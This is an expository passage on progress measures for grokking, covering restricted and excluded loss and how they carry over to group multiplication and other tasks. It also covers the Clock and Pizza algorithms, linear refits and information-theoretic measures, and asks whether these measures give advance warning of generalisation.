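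The broader objection is sound, and the controls of Nanda and colleagues already support it, since a weight decay of 1 did not lead to generalisation with 10% of the pairs. The objection counts against any claim that weight decay alone explains grokking, but it doesn't conflict with the order of the three phases in the main run. The layout experiments do reveal a weakness in restricted loss. If a network learns a rule that works in only part of the table, the projection onto waves in $a+b$ still gives all pairs with the same sum identical logits, so restricted loss can't show where the rule fails.

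## Using the two losses on other tasks and other algorithms

Both losses require a list of the waves that carry the general rule, and waves in $a+b$ are specific to modular addition. A month after the paper on modular addition, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda published *A Toy Model of Universality* (February 2023). They trained networks to combine the elements of other mathematical groups, found a replacement for the waves, and redefined both losses for that task.

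### Shuffles as matrices

A group is a set of actions in which any two actions combine to give another action in the set, and every action has an inverse that undoes it. The six ways of shuffling three cards form a group. Let $p$ swap the first two cards and $q$ swap the last two. Starting from ABC, $p$ followed by $q$ gives BCA, while $q$ followed by $p$ gives CAB, so the order matters. Addition modulo 113 is also a group, but the order makes no difference there.

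A representation gives each action a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined action. For the two swaps,

$$p = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad q = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad qp = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand matrix acts first, so $qp$ turns ABC into BCA.

The sign is a simpler representation that assigns each shuffle one number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Half of the shuffles share each value, so the sign alone can't identify a shuffle.

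A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. Irreducible representations play the same role as frequencies in modular addition, where frequency $k$ corresponds to the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate the plane by $wa$. A single complex number can describe such a rotation, but *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) notes that groups in which the order of multiplication matters also need matrices.

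Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and score each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. For the card matrices, the trace is the number of cards that end up back where they started after applying the combined shuffle $ab$ and undoing $c$. All three cards return only if $c = ab$. For rotations, the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so Fourier multiplication is a special case.

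### Filtering by representation

The main experiment used $S_5$, the group of all 120 shuffles of five objects, with 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs as training data. The network had separate embeddings for the two inputs, one layer of 128 neurons and no attention. After training, its logits depended mainly on the sign representation and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues applied the filter to the neurons. Let $h(a,b)$ be one neuron's activation, and let $\rho_{ij}(ab)$ be an entry of the matrix for the combined shuffle, with the matrices chosen to preserve lengths. For $S_5$, the strength of that entry in the neuron's activation is

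$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{d}{120^2}\sum_{a,b} h(a,b)\,\rho_{ij}(ab)$$

where $d$ is the number of rows in the matrix. The filtered activation is the sum of the terms $\alpha_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}(ab)$ over the key representations. Here that means 17 terms, 16 from the standard representation and one from the sign. For restricted loss, only the filtered activations go through the output layer. For excluded loss, the filtered part is subtracted first. Because the output layer only takes weighted sums, this is equivalent to filtering the logits, apart from any difference in how the constant term is treated.

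The finished network had a loss of $2.4\times10^{-6}$. Removing the standard representation from the neurons raised it to 7.55, above the 4.79 that a network with no information would have. Removing the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009.

The filter separates stored answers less cleanly here than in modular addition. If a lookup table added 20 to the correct logit on every training pair, the filter would leave the correct answer with a restricted logit of $8 \times 17/120 \approx 1.13$, compared with 0.53 in the earlier example. More of the lookup table's contribution passes through the filter as the number of key representations grows.

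### The phases on $S_5$

The three phases appeared again, over a longer period. Memorisation lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation ran from 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup ran from 87,000 to 120,000. Excluded loss rose during circuit formation while training and test loss stayed flat. Restricted loss had begun to fall by the end of that phase, before test loss dropped.

But shuffles also allow a partial rule, based on their sign, that addition modulo 113 does not. The network learned the sign at around epoch 250 and the standard representation only at around epoch 50,000. Knowing the sign narrows 120 candidates to 60, which lowers the loss from 4.79 to 4.09 at best. Some smaller networks learned the sign early and never generalised, so this early progress doesn't show that a network will find the full rule.

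Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, examined this partial rule in twenty networks trained on $S_5$. They split the logits into a part built from the group's representations and a remainder, which initially matched the memorised answers. At step 10,000, the sign made up 96% of the first part, although the sign alone can't give an accuracy above 1 in 60. The median network generalised at step 64,050. A four-dimensional representation that can identify every shuffle didn't overtake the sign until just before test accuracy finished rising.

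Before training, Jeong and colleagues also used the group's structure to calculate which small subspaces could support the full rule. When they confined the embeddings to one of these subspaces, the median network generalised at step 150. This is stronger evidence that the representation matters than a correlation during training would be.

In principle, a researcher could use such a subspace to compute restricted loss before training finishes. But eight of the twenty unrestricted networks generalised fully with only 33% to 58% of their embeddings' squared size in the predicted subspace. Some $S_5$ networks in Chughtai and colleagues' study also used five-dimensional representations, so a list of representations fixed in advance could leave out part of the rule.

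### Seven groups and two architectures

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four random seeds for each of two architectures. One architecture was an MLP, which has no attention, and the other was a one-layer transformer. The groups were two cyclic groups (addition modulo 113 and modulo 118), the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and six objects, and the even permutations of five objects.

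The table shows how many of the 56 networks gave the expected final values. "Chance" means the loss of a network that gives every answer equal probability.

| Groups and architecture | Networks | Excluded loss above chance | Restricted loss below test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, MLP | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Cyclic, transformer | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Other five groups, MLP | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Other five groups, transformer | 20 | 20 | 14 |

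The results for excluded loss are uniform, in that every finished network depended on its key representations. Restricted loss is less consistent. Chughtai and colleagues summarise the results as showing that restriction doesn't harm performance, but it raised the loss in 14 of the 16 cyclic networks. In one transformer trained modulo 118, test loss was $1.6\times10^{-7}$ and restricted loss was 1.01, so the filter had removed something the network needed.

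They don't explain the gap, but either of two details in their method could contribute to it. They don't mention the constant term that Nanda and colleagues kept when they define the loss, and their threshold for a key representation may have excluded weak but useful ones.

A transformer trained on the even shuffles showed the opposite pattern, with a test loss of 0.195 and a restricted loss of $1.3\times10^{-10}$. Its general part was almost perfect, but other parts of the network still interfered with it.

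These are final values, so they don't show whether all seven groups went through the same three phases. The detailed phase analysis covers only $S_5$. In a second $S_5$ run, test loss dropped twice, with a plateau in between while the network learned another representation, so a single sequence of three phases doesn't describe every run, even on the same task.

### Matrices or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the shuffles of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion about its algorithm. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the case of the sign. They argued that its neurons instead test whether the answer belongs to particular sets of shuffles, called cosets.

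One such set contains every shuffle that moves object 1 to position 5. In Stander and colleagues' example, a neuron receives one of five values (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) from each of the two inputs. The values add up to zero exactly when the combined shuffle belongs to the set. The neuron fires if the total is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed fires if it is negative. If either fires, the combined shuffle is outside the set. The 25 combinations of object and position together identify any shuffle of five objects.

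The evidence came from 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the shuffles of six objects. For over 99% of neurons, grouping the inputs by the cosets of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one) reduced the variation in the neuron's input values. For most, almost no variation remained within each coset. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single neuron detect both positive and negative totals, the average loss on $S_5$ fell from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The coset account predicts this improvement, and Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account does not.

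The two accounts can give the same restricted loss, though. In the basic case, the matrix account scores a candidate $c$ by counting the objects that return to their original positions after applying $ab$ and then undoing $c$. The coset account counts the object-and-position sets that contain both $ab$ and $c$. These counts are always equal, because an object returns to its original position exactly when $ab$ and $c$ send it to the same place. The standard representation's trace is this count minus one, and subtracting one from every logit doesn't affect the loss.

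A low restricted loss therefore shows that certain functions of $ab$ are enough to answer correctly, but not that the network computes them by multiplying matrices. The measure can still be valid if the researcher is wrong about the algorithm but has identified the right functions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, largely reconciled the two accounts. They found that each neuron is nearly constant on cosets and also uses a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Both properties follow if the representation's matrices permute a finite set of vectors. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron projects these vectors onto one direction, and the combined output of many neurons depends only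 on how far the candidate is from the correct answer.

This also helps explain which representations networks learn. Two four-dimensional representations of $S_5$ can both identify every shuffle, but the smallest set of vectors has five members for the first and ten for the second. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100. Networks more often learn the representation that needs fewer neurons.

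To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a lower limit on a network's accuracy without trying every input. For 45 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the proven limit was at least 95%. The limit based on cosets alone was always zero. Wu and colleagues also applied Stander and colleagues' interventions to a network that they knew could not fit the coset account. The results were still in the same direction, so the interventions give only weak support for that account.

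Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, but all of the networks had both properties. The evidence therefore supports filtering by representation more strongly than it supports any complete account of how the neurons work together.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A different algorithm can also change the logits themselves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found this in networks trained on addition modulo 59. They call Fourier multiplication the Clock algorithm, and they call the different method used by networks with fixed, equal attention the Pizza algorithm. Yip and colleagues later analysed networks with this kind of attention.

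The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, while the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. These directions are opposite, but both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. The answer therefore depends only on which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about the sum.

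For one frequency, the logits are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the absolute value of the factor in Yip and colleagues' account, and it is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles in a network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

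A restricted loss that keeps only waves in $a+b$ would replace the extra factor with its average, $2/\pi$ (about 0.64). Excluded loss would keep the difference between the factor and this average. The table gives the resulting strength of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ for one circle.

| Angle between $a$ and $b$ | Full network | Restricted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
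| 120° | 0.50 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

Restricted loss would therefore hide the algorithm's main weakness. It would give opposite pairs the same strong, correct signal as every other pair, although the full network gets no signal for them from this circle. The effect could be large for a single circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network's embeddings, overall accuracy was 32.8%, with zero accuracy for certain values of $a-b$. With three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

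Excluded loss would have the reverse problem, because part of the general rule would remain after the deletion. In an exact one-circle Pizza network with no memorised answers, the excluded logits would still favour the correct answer for about 56% of pairs and wrong answers for the rest. The loss could still rise as the network came to depend on the rule, but it would no longer measure memorisation alone.

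Waves in $a+b$ account for about 81% of the variance of an exact Pizza logit. Most of the rest, another 18%, comes from waves in $a$ alone and in $b$ alone, at twice the key frequency. The wider set of 40 terms in the original ablation would not capture these waves, because it includes only terms at the key frequencies. A researcher could add them to the filter, but would first need to know that the network uses the Pizza algorithm.

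Zhong and colleagues test for that with a measure called distance irrelevance. It is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 for their main Pizza network and 0.85 for their main Clock network. They also found sharp transitions between the two algorithms as they varied the network's width and the strength of attention, and some networks used neither. Running this test before computing restricted loss would be safer than inferring the algorithm from the architecture.

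Later work makes the division between the algorithms less clear. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed Zhong and colleagues' published trained networks and found nearly the same disc-shaped arrangement inside the Clock and Pizza networks. McCracken and colleagues describe both in terms of approximate cosets. At frequency 15 on a clock with 59 positions, a wave repeats about every 3.93 positions, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to numbers four places away. Exact cosets of this kind can't exist there because 59 is prime. Networks that share this description may still differ in how much their logits depend on $a-b$, which is what matters for restricted loss.

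### Separating the solutions by neuron

Another approach splits the network into groups of neurons. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) treats grokking on sparse parity as a competition between a sparse subnetwork and a dense one. Each input has 40 random signs, three of them relevant, and there are 1,000 training examples. The network has one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons.

The output of such a network is a sum of the neurons' contributions, so any division into a sparse group $S$ and a dense group $D$ splits the output exactly:

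$$f(x) = \sum_{i\in S} u_i h_i(x) + \sum_{i\in D} u_i h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is a neuron's activation and $u_i$ is its output weight. If the sparse group carries the general rule, the loss computed from that group alone would serve as restricted loss, and the dense group's loss on the training data would serve as excluded loss. This method needs no Fourier transform, but the researcher still has to decide which neurons belong to each group.

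The approach suits parity because a few neurons are enough for the rule. The product of three signs depends only on their sum, which has four possible values. In modular addition, the unwanted waves cancel only across many neurons, so keeping a small group could damage the rule. A single neuron could also contribute to both the rule and the stored answers, and dividing the network by neurons would not separate those contributions.

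### Further tasks

Researchers can also define the filter directly from the correct answers when these form a simple pattern, as *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) does for a parity checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid. They then don't need to work out the algorithm inside the network, but they still need to know the rule the network should learn.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that the measures for parity, modular addition and groups each use the algebraic structure of their own task. That structure must also be visible in the network's inputs. Jeong and colleagues report that their filter works no better than a random subspace of the same size when the group elements reach the network through an ordinary encoder.

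## Measures that do not require knowing the algorithm

A researcher must already know which waves or matrices carry the general rule to compute restricted or excluded loss. Nobody knows this for most networks. Nanda and colleagues expected larger models to need progress measures that don't depend on the task. Most later proposals measure either how useful a network's hidden features are or how simple the network has become.

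### A training loss that levels off above zero

Fitting a new output layer to a network's features can show how useful they are. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, did this with modular-addition networks whose training loss levelled off well above zero while test accuracy rose. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the training loss was already close to zero during the plateau, so it had little room to fall.

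Cross-entropy is an average over the training pairs, so a constant training loss means only that the network's average confidence in the correct answers is constant. A loss of 1.48, typical of these networks, corresponds to a probability of about 23% for the correct answer. If the other 30 possible answers share the rest equally, each gets 2.6%, so the network answers every training question correctly but without confidence. Its features and test answers can change a lot while the average stays the same.

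The loss stays up because the training method limits the size of the output weights. Each update shrinks them by a fixed proportion and then adds a step of fixed length. With the decay set to 0.2, the shrinkage cancels the step once the norm of the output weights reaches 1/0.2 = 5, so the network can't keep lowering its loss by enlarging them.

A variant of the Muon optimiser updates the hidden weights. It splits the gradient into independent directions and moves the weights equally far along each, again with a fixed total step length. Because the steps don't shrink with the gradient, as they do in ordinary gradient descent, the hidden weights can keep moving while the loss is flat.

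### The Fourier fraction and the train-only refit

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan track the hidden features with two quantities. The Fourier fraction, $A_H$, measures how much of the hidden neurons' activity depends only on the sum $a+b$. Let $h_i(a,b)$ be the activity of neuron $i$ on one question, minus the neuron's average over all questions, and let $\bar h_i(a+b)$ be the average of $h_i$ over all questions with the same sum. Then

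$$A_H = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{a,b} \bar h_i(a+b)^2}{\sum_i \sum_{a,b} h_i(a,b)^2}$$

The fraction is 1 if every neuron responds only to the sum. A neuron that fires whenever $a = 0$ adds nothing to the numerator, because every sum has exactly one such question. A neuron that responds only to a single stored question has a fraction of $1/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the modulus. For $p = 31$ that is 0.031, which is roughly what pure memorisation would give.

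The averages $\bar h_i$ are made of waves in $a+b$ at all frequencies, so the measure doesn't require a list of key frequencies. It still depends on the structure of the task, because the researcher must group every possible question by its sum. It also leaves out the output layer, so a high fraction doesn't guarantee correct answers. Correct answers are also possible with a low fraction, since the theoretically best solution for a related type of network that squares its inputs has a fraction of only 0.4.

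The train-only refit needs no such structure. It freezes the hidden features at a checkpoint and fits a new output layer $B$ on the training pairs alone:

$$\hat B = \arg\min_B \left\{ \lVert H_T B - Y_T \rVert^2 + \tau \lVert B \rVert^2 \right\}$$

Here $H_T$ contains the hidden activity on the training pairs, $Y_T$ encodes their correct answers, and $\tau$ sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty in this method, called ridge regression, favours features that many training pairs share, since one weight on a shared feature can replace many separate ones. The researcher then measures the new layer's accuracy on the test pairs but never puts the layer into the network, so training continues unchanged.

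| Measure | Needs the task's structure | Needs the finished network | Needs every possible input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fourier fraction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Train-only refit | No | No | No |

The refit doesn't require knowing the algorithm, but it explains less than excluded loss does. If the refit reaches 90% test accuracy, the features support a solution that generalises well, but the result doesn't identify that solution. It also doesn't show that the network's own output layer relies on the solution, which excluded loss measures.

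### Twenty runs with modulus 31

The main experiment used networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Each of the 20 runs had new starting weights and a new random choice of 768 training pairs, which left 193 for testing. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan had chosen the settings on earlier runs and had also fixed the period they would examine, from update 4,500 to update 12,000.

| Measure | Update 4,500 | Update 12,000 |
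|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |
| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |

During this period, the highest training loss in each run was only 6.3% to 7.8% above the lowest. The refit, computed every 500 updates, first reached 90% test accuracy at update 6,500 in all 20 runs. The networks themselves reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, more than 3,000 updates later.

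The Fourier fraction rose mainly because other activity declined. The total variation in hidden activity fell to about a fifth of its earlier value, while the part that depends on the sum grew by 22% to 31%. The decline in other activity alone would have raised the fraction from about 0.02 to about 0.09.

The refit's early success could come from a change in what the features represent or from the penalty having a stronger effect. The norm of the hidden weights fell from about 130 to about 57 over the same period, while the refit's penalty stayed fixed. A fixed penalty has a stronger effect on smaller features. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan acknowledge that their result doesn't separate the two explanations.

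The training loss also gave some information, falling by 1.5% to 3.4% while the networks' test accuracy climbed from 10% to 90%. To find out whether test accuracy could recover without such a fall, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan preregistered a test with modulus 23. Only 10 of 20 new runs met the criterion, short of the 18 required. The pair then preregistered a weaker test that followed the networks only up to 50% test accuracy, and all 20 new runs passed.

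Finding settings that produce a flat loss took a lot of searching, and the settings often failed when the modulus changed. With one fixed recipe, the loss stayed within 10% in 17 of 20 runs for modulus 17 and in 2 of 20 for modulus 19, but in none for moduli 11, 13, 23 and 29. Deeper networks did better after tuning. With three to five hidden layers and modulus 31, 117 of 120 runs made most of their test improvement while the loss was nearly flat. The experiments show that a network can keep learning while its loss is flat, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

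### Two theorems about flat loss

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that flat loss and delayed generalisation can occur together. Their two theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, trained with the same fixed-length updates but without weight decay on the output layer. Both theorems require the starting weights to lie in a specially constructed region.

In one theorem, the training set contains the pairs for which $b-a$ is a nonzero square modulo $p$, a little under half the table. For every prime $p$ of at least 101 and a wide enough network, all training answers stay correct by a small margin, and the training loss stays just below $\ln p$, the loss of a network with no information, and within 0.0201 of it. Meanwhile, test accuracy rises from zero to 100%, and the Fourier fraction increases by more than 0.0998.

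The proof builds the network from three groups of neurons. A core group keeps the training answers correct throughout. A second group is active only on test questions and contributes towards wrong answers. The third adds activity unrelated to the sum but affects no answer. Weight decay shrinks the second and third groups, and the test answers become correct once the second group's contribution is weaker than the core's. This resembles the earlier two-part example with a constant $g$ and a shrinking $m$, so the theorem describes something closer to cleanup than to the formation of a new circuit.

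The other theorem allows the loss to settle at any chosen positive level and uses a random training set that includes each pair with probability 4/5. For large enough primes, with probability at least $1 - 2/\sqrt{p}$ over the choice of training pairs, the loss stays within 5% of the chosen level. The refit is accurate from the first update, but the network becomes accurate only at the end. The Fourier fraction rises at every update but stays very small. The starting features can already express any function on the addition table, so the refit improves because it selects a better solution from them, not because they gain new information.

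These networks are far wider than the ones in the experiments. At $p = 101$, the theorem with the structured training set requires at least 515,302 neurons, and the other theorem would set the width at about 102 million. Neither theorem shows that training from ordinary random weights ever reaches the required starting region.

### The refit in transformers

The train-only refit lost its lead when Kumar and Sankaranarayanan moved to a one-layer transformer similar to that of Nanda and colleagues, using modulus 113 and training on 20% of the pairs. They multiplied all the logits by a number that slowly fell from 2 towards 1, which made the network less confident over time. Training loss therefore rose by a median of 33% while test accuracy was climbing.

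In all ten runs the refit reached 50% test accuracy later than the network, by a median of 1,200 updates. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan attribute the delay to the refit giving all 56 frequencies equal weight, whereas the transformer's features carried only 7 to 13 of them when the network reached 50%.

They then limited the refit to the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training data, and it reached 50% before the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates. But filtering the network's own logits to the same eight frequencies gave about the same lead, so the gain came from filtering out memorised terms, not from fitting a new layer. That filter is close to the one used for restricted loss, and it also requires knowing that the solution consists of waves. Without task knowledge, the refit didn't reveal the hidden progress in the type of network for which restricted loss was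 designed.

### Separating the representation from the readout

*Two Speeds of Learning*, from May 2026, uses a similar split on a wider range of tasks. It writes the network as

$$f(x) = W\phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of values that enters the last layer, called the representation, and $W$ is the last layer itself, called the readout. (This use of "representation" has nothing to do with the matrices of group theory.) The framework has four kinds of measure:

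- The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which the answers usually stay separable. To find it, project the representations onto a random lower-dimensional space and check whether a flat boundary still separates inputs with different correct answers. The critical dimension is about the size at which this succeeds half the time, so a lower value means better-separated answers.
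- Four geometric measures describe the clusters of inputs that share a correct answer. They cover each cluster's size and number of dimensions, and how far the clusters' centres and directions of spread line up with one another.
- Linear probe accuracy is the accuracy of a new readout trained on the frozen representation. It works like the train-only refit, but with cross-entropy and strong weight decay instead of ridge regression.
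- Label alignment compares how similar the representations of two inputs are with whether the inputs have the same correct answer. Under simplifying assumptions, it indicates how quickly a new readout would start to learn from the current representation.

The critical dimension can detect changes that the accuracy of the best possible readout does not show. Suppose the centres of two clusters stay a fixed distance apart while both clusters stretch parallel to the boundary between them. The best boundary still separates them as well as before, but most random projections now mix them, so the critical dimension rises.

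The experiments covered addition modulo 113, shuffles of five objects, and sparse parity with three relevant signs out of 40. Each task was run on an MLP and a transformer, with three seeds per combination. In every combination, the critical dimension began falling before test accuracy began to rise. This early fall made up roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data and 5% to 50% on test data. It includes the fall before the network had fitted its training set, so not all of it happened during the plateau.

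Label alignment was higher on training data than on test data before generalisation, and the gap was usually widest during the plateau. The gap was much smaller in comparison networks that generalised without a delay. *Two Speeds of Learning* concludes that the representation improves slowly from the start, while the readout quickly adapts to the training examples. This conclusion agrees with the evidence from excluded loss that learning continues during the plateau. The label alignment measurements cover six combinations of task and architecture, without a separate filter for each.

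The measures don't reveal the rule, though, which the paper presents as a trade-off for making no assumptions about the task. The geometric measures do distinguish the two architectures. In MLPs, the clusters' centres became more aligned and their directions of spread less aligned, while the opposite happened in transformers. But the paper is inconsistent about whether greater alignment between the directions of spread makes the answers easier or harder to separate, so the difference explains little about how either network computes its answers.

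Separating the representation from the readout does not separate a general rule from stored answers, because the rule and the stored answers can use the same hidden features and output weights. Excluded loss could show that the training answers increasingly depended on the key waves, whereas a good linear probe shows only that a better readout is available.

*Two Speeds of Learning* also reports a case where delayed generalisation had a different cause. Liu and colleagues had induced grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by starting from unusually large weights and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. In a rerun, the linear probe became less accurate during the plateau and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The network's final test accuracy was only about 80%. With normal starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and the warning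 signs both disappeared. A test accuracy curve can therefore look like grokking even when the representation is getting worse during the plateau.

### Simplicity on images and film reviews

The MNIST result matters for *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha, 2024), which used almost the same set-up. Golechha trained a three-layer MLP on 1,000 images for 100,000 steps, with starting weights eight times their normal size. The paper proposes three measures that can be computed for most networks without any knowledge of the task.

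Activation sparsity is the share of neuron activities below a small threshold, so it rises when more neurons are switched off. Absolute weight entropy is meant to measure how widely the sizes of the weights are spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}| \log |w_{ij}|$$

Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the network's output probabilities change when a random 10% of a layer's weights are set to zero. A low value means the output doesn't depend heavily on any particular small group of weights.

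Golechha reports that activation sparsity levelled off just before test accuracy rose, and that weight entropy stayed constant while the network was overfitting, then fell sharply as it generalised. Nanda and colleagues' definition requires a progress measure to change before the visible jump, so weight entropy does not qualify and does not reveal hidden learning beforehand.

Weight entropy also mixes up the spread of the weights with their size. It can fall because small weights shrink or because large ones grow, even if their relative sizes stay the same. Halving a weight of 0.1 reduces its contribution to the total from 0.23 to 0.15, and doubling a weight of 1 reduces its contribution from 0 to −1.39. Gu and colleagues' embedding measure has a similar problem with scale.

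Golechha added a small term to the loss that rewarded larger weights, and the network still grokked while its total weight norm kept rising. Grokking in this set-up therefore doesn't require the total weight norm to fall. The weights responsible for memorisation may still have shrunk while others grew.

He also tested the measures on a recurrent network that classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The paper claims that the new measures track generalisation better than the weight norm does, but it presents both sets of results mainly as curves and gives no correlation coefficients. It also describes the training inconsistently, giving the loss as cross-entropy in the text and squared error in the list of settings. Classifying reviews is a more realistic task than modular addition, but it is still very different from training a language model to predict text, which neither Golechha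 nor *Two Speeds of Learning* attempted.

*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) uses another measure of simplicity, BDM, which treats data as simpler if a shorter program can reproduce it. BDM breaks the data into small blocks and estimates how short that program could be. It fell abruptly in both a 2-layer and a 48-layer model, at the same time as test accuracy jumped. Changing the numerical precision or the block size altered the values but not the timing. Because the fall coincides with the jump, it doesn't show what the network was learning beforehand.

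### Information shared between neurons

A group of neurons can carry information that no single neuron carries. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) look for this information during training. They object that Nanda and colleagues' measures are specific to one task and hard to scale.

Their approach distinguishes redundancy from synergy. Three neurons that always switch on and off together are redundant, since the state of any one determines the state of the others. An example of synergy is two neurons that are each on half the time, independently of each other, and a third that is on only when exactly one of them is on. The state of one neuron doesn't help predict the state of either of the others, but the states of any two determine the third.

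O-information combines both effects in one number. For $n$ neurons with activities $X_1, \dots, X_n$, it is

$$\Omega = (n-2)H(X) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[H(X_i) - H(X_{-i})\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe a set of activities, and $X_{-i}$ is all the neurons except $i$. The value of $\Omega$ is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. The three identical neurons have $\Omega = 1$ if they are on half the time, and the three in the synergy example have $\Omega = -1$.

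In networks trained on modular arithmetic with modulus 97, Clauw and colleagues found several distinct phases before grokking, including an early peak in synergy. They also report that weight decay and the choice of starting weights can strengthen the transition, which they attribute to synergy between neurons. These results show that synergy changes along with generalisation. They are weaker evidence that synergy causes generalisation, because weight decay and the starting weights affect many other properties of a network, including how long it can keep its stored answers.

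Synergy would fit what researchers know about Fourier multiplication, where unwanted waves cancel only when the output layer adds up many neurons. But the same value of $\Omega$ could come from a very different computation. $\Omega$ also has no equivalent of the key frequencies, so a researcher can't remove the synergistic part from the logits and test whether the answers depend on it, as excluded loss does for the key waves. Calculating it also takes much more computation for wide networks. A layer of 512 neurons, the size used by Nanda and colleagues, contains about 22 million groups of three.

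## Whether progress measures give advance warning

A measure can change before test loss does without being any use as a warning. Its value as a warning depends on three separate claims:

- The measure moves before test loss. A researcher can check this after training by comparing the two curves.
- A researcher can compute the measure during training, before the outcome is clear.
- The measure predicts whether the network will generalise, and roughly when.

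The modular-addition experiments support only the claim that restricted loss and excluded loss change before the network generalises. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, excluded loss rose for about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped.

### The hindsight problem

Nobody could have computed either loss at epoch 5,000 of that run, because both depend on key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified from the run's finished network and then applied to its earlier checkpoints.

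Taking the largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies partly avoids this problem, but a researcher would still have to know that the rule consists of waves in $a+b$.

Nanda and colleagues give no equivalent for restricted loss, and one would be harder to construct. A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the runner-up, so a researcher would have to try sets of frequencies, and there are about 3.8 million sets of five. Keeping all 56 frequencies would avoid the search but would also keep too much of what the network has memorised. The constructed lookup table, which contains no rule, would have a restricted loss of 0.25 with all 56 frequencies, compared with 4.21 with only the five key frequencies.

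Knowing the frequencies in advance would not be enough to predict when a network will generalise, either. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general notion of criticality that would let them predict when the transition will happen. All five of their runs finished memorising at about the same epoch but generalised at different times. A prediction would need a rule, such as a level of excluded loss at which test loss starts to drop, and a test of that rule on new runs. Nanda and colleagues leave this to future work.

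### Restricted loss on a checkerboard

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang adapted both losses to a task that avoids the hindsight problem. The network receives two integers from 0 to 47 and classifies whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). The correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid of all 2,304 pairs. The training set contained 267 of these pairs, and the network was an MLP with four hidden layers of 128 units.

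The network has a single logit $L_{ij}$ for each pair, which is positive when it answers "same". Write $\bar L$ for the average logit over the grid. The checkerboard pattern and its strength in the logits are

$$R_{ij} = \frac{(-1)^{i+j}}{48}, \qquad s = \sum_{i,j}\left(L_{ij}-\bar L\right)R_{ij}$$

The restricted logits are $\bar L + sR_{ij}$, and the excluded logits are $L_{ij} - sR_{ij}$. As in modular addition, excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs. Lin and Wang computed restricted loss on the test pairs.

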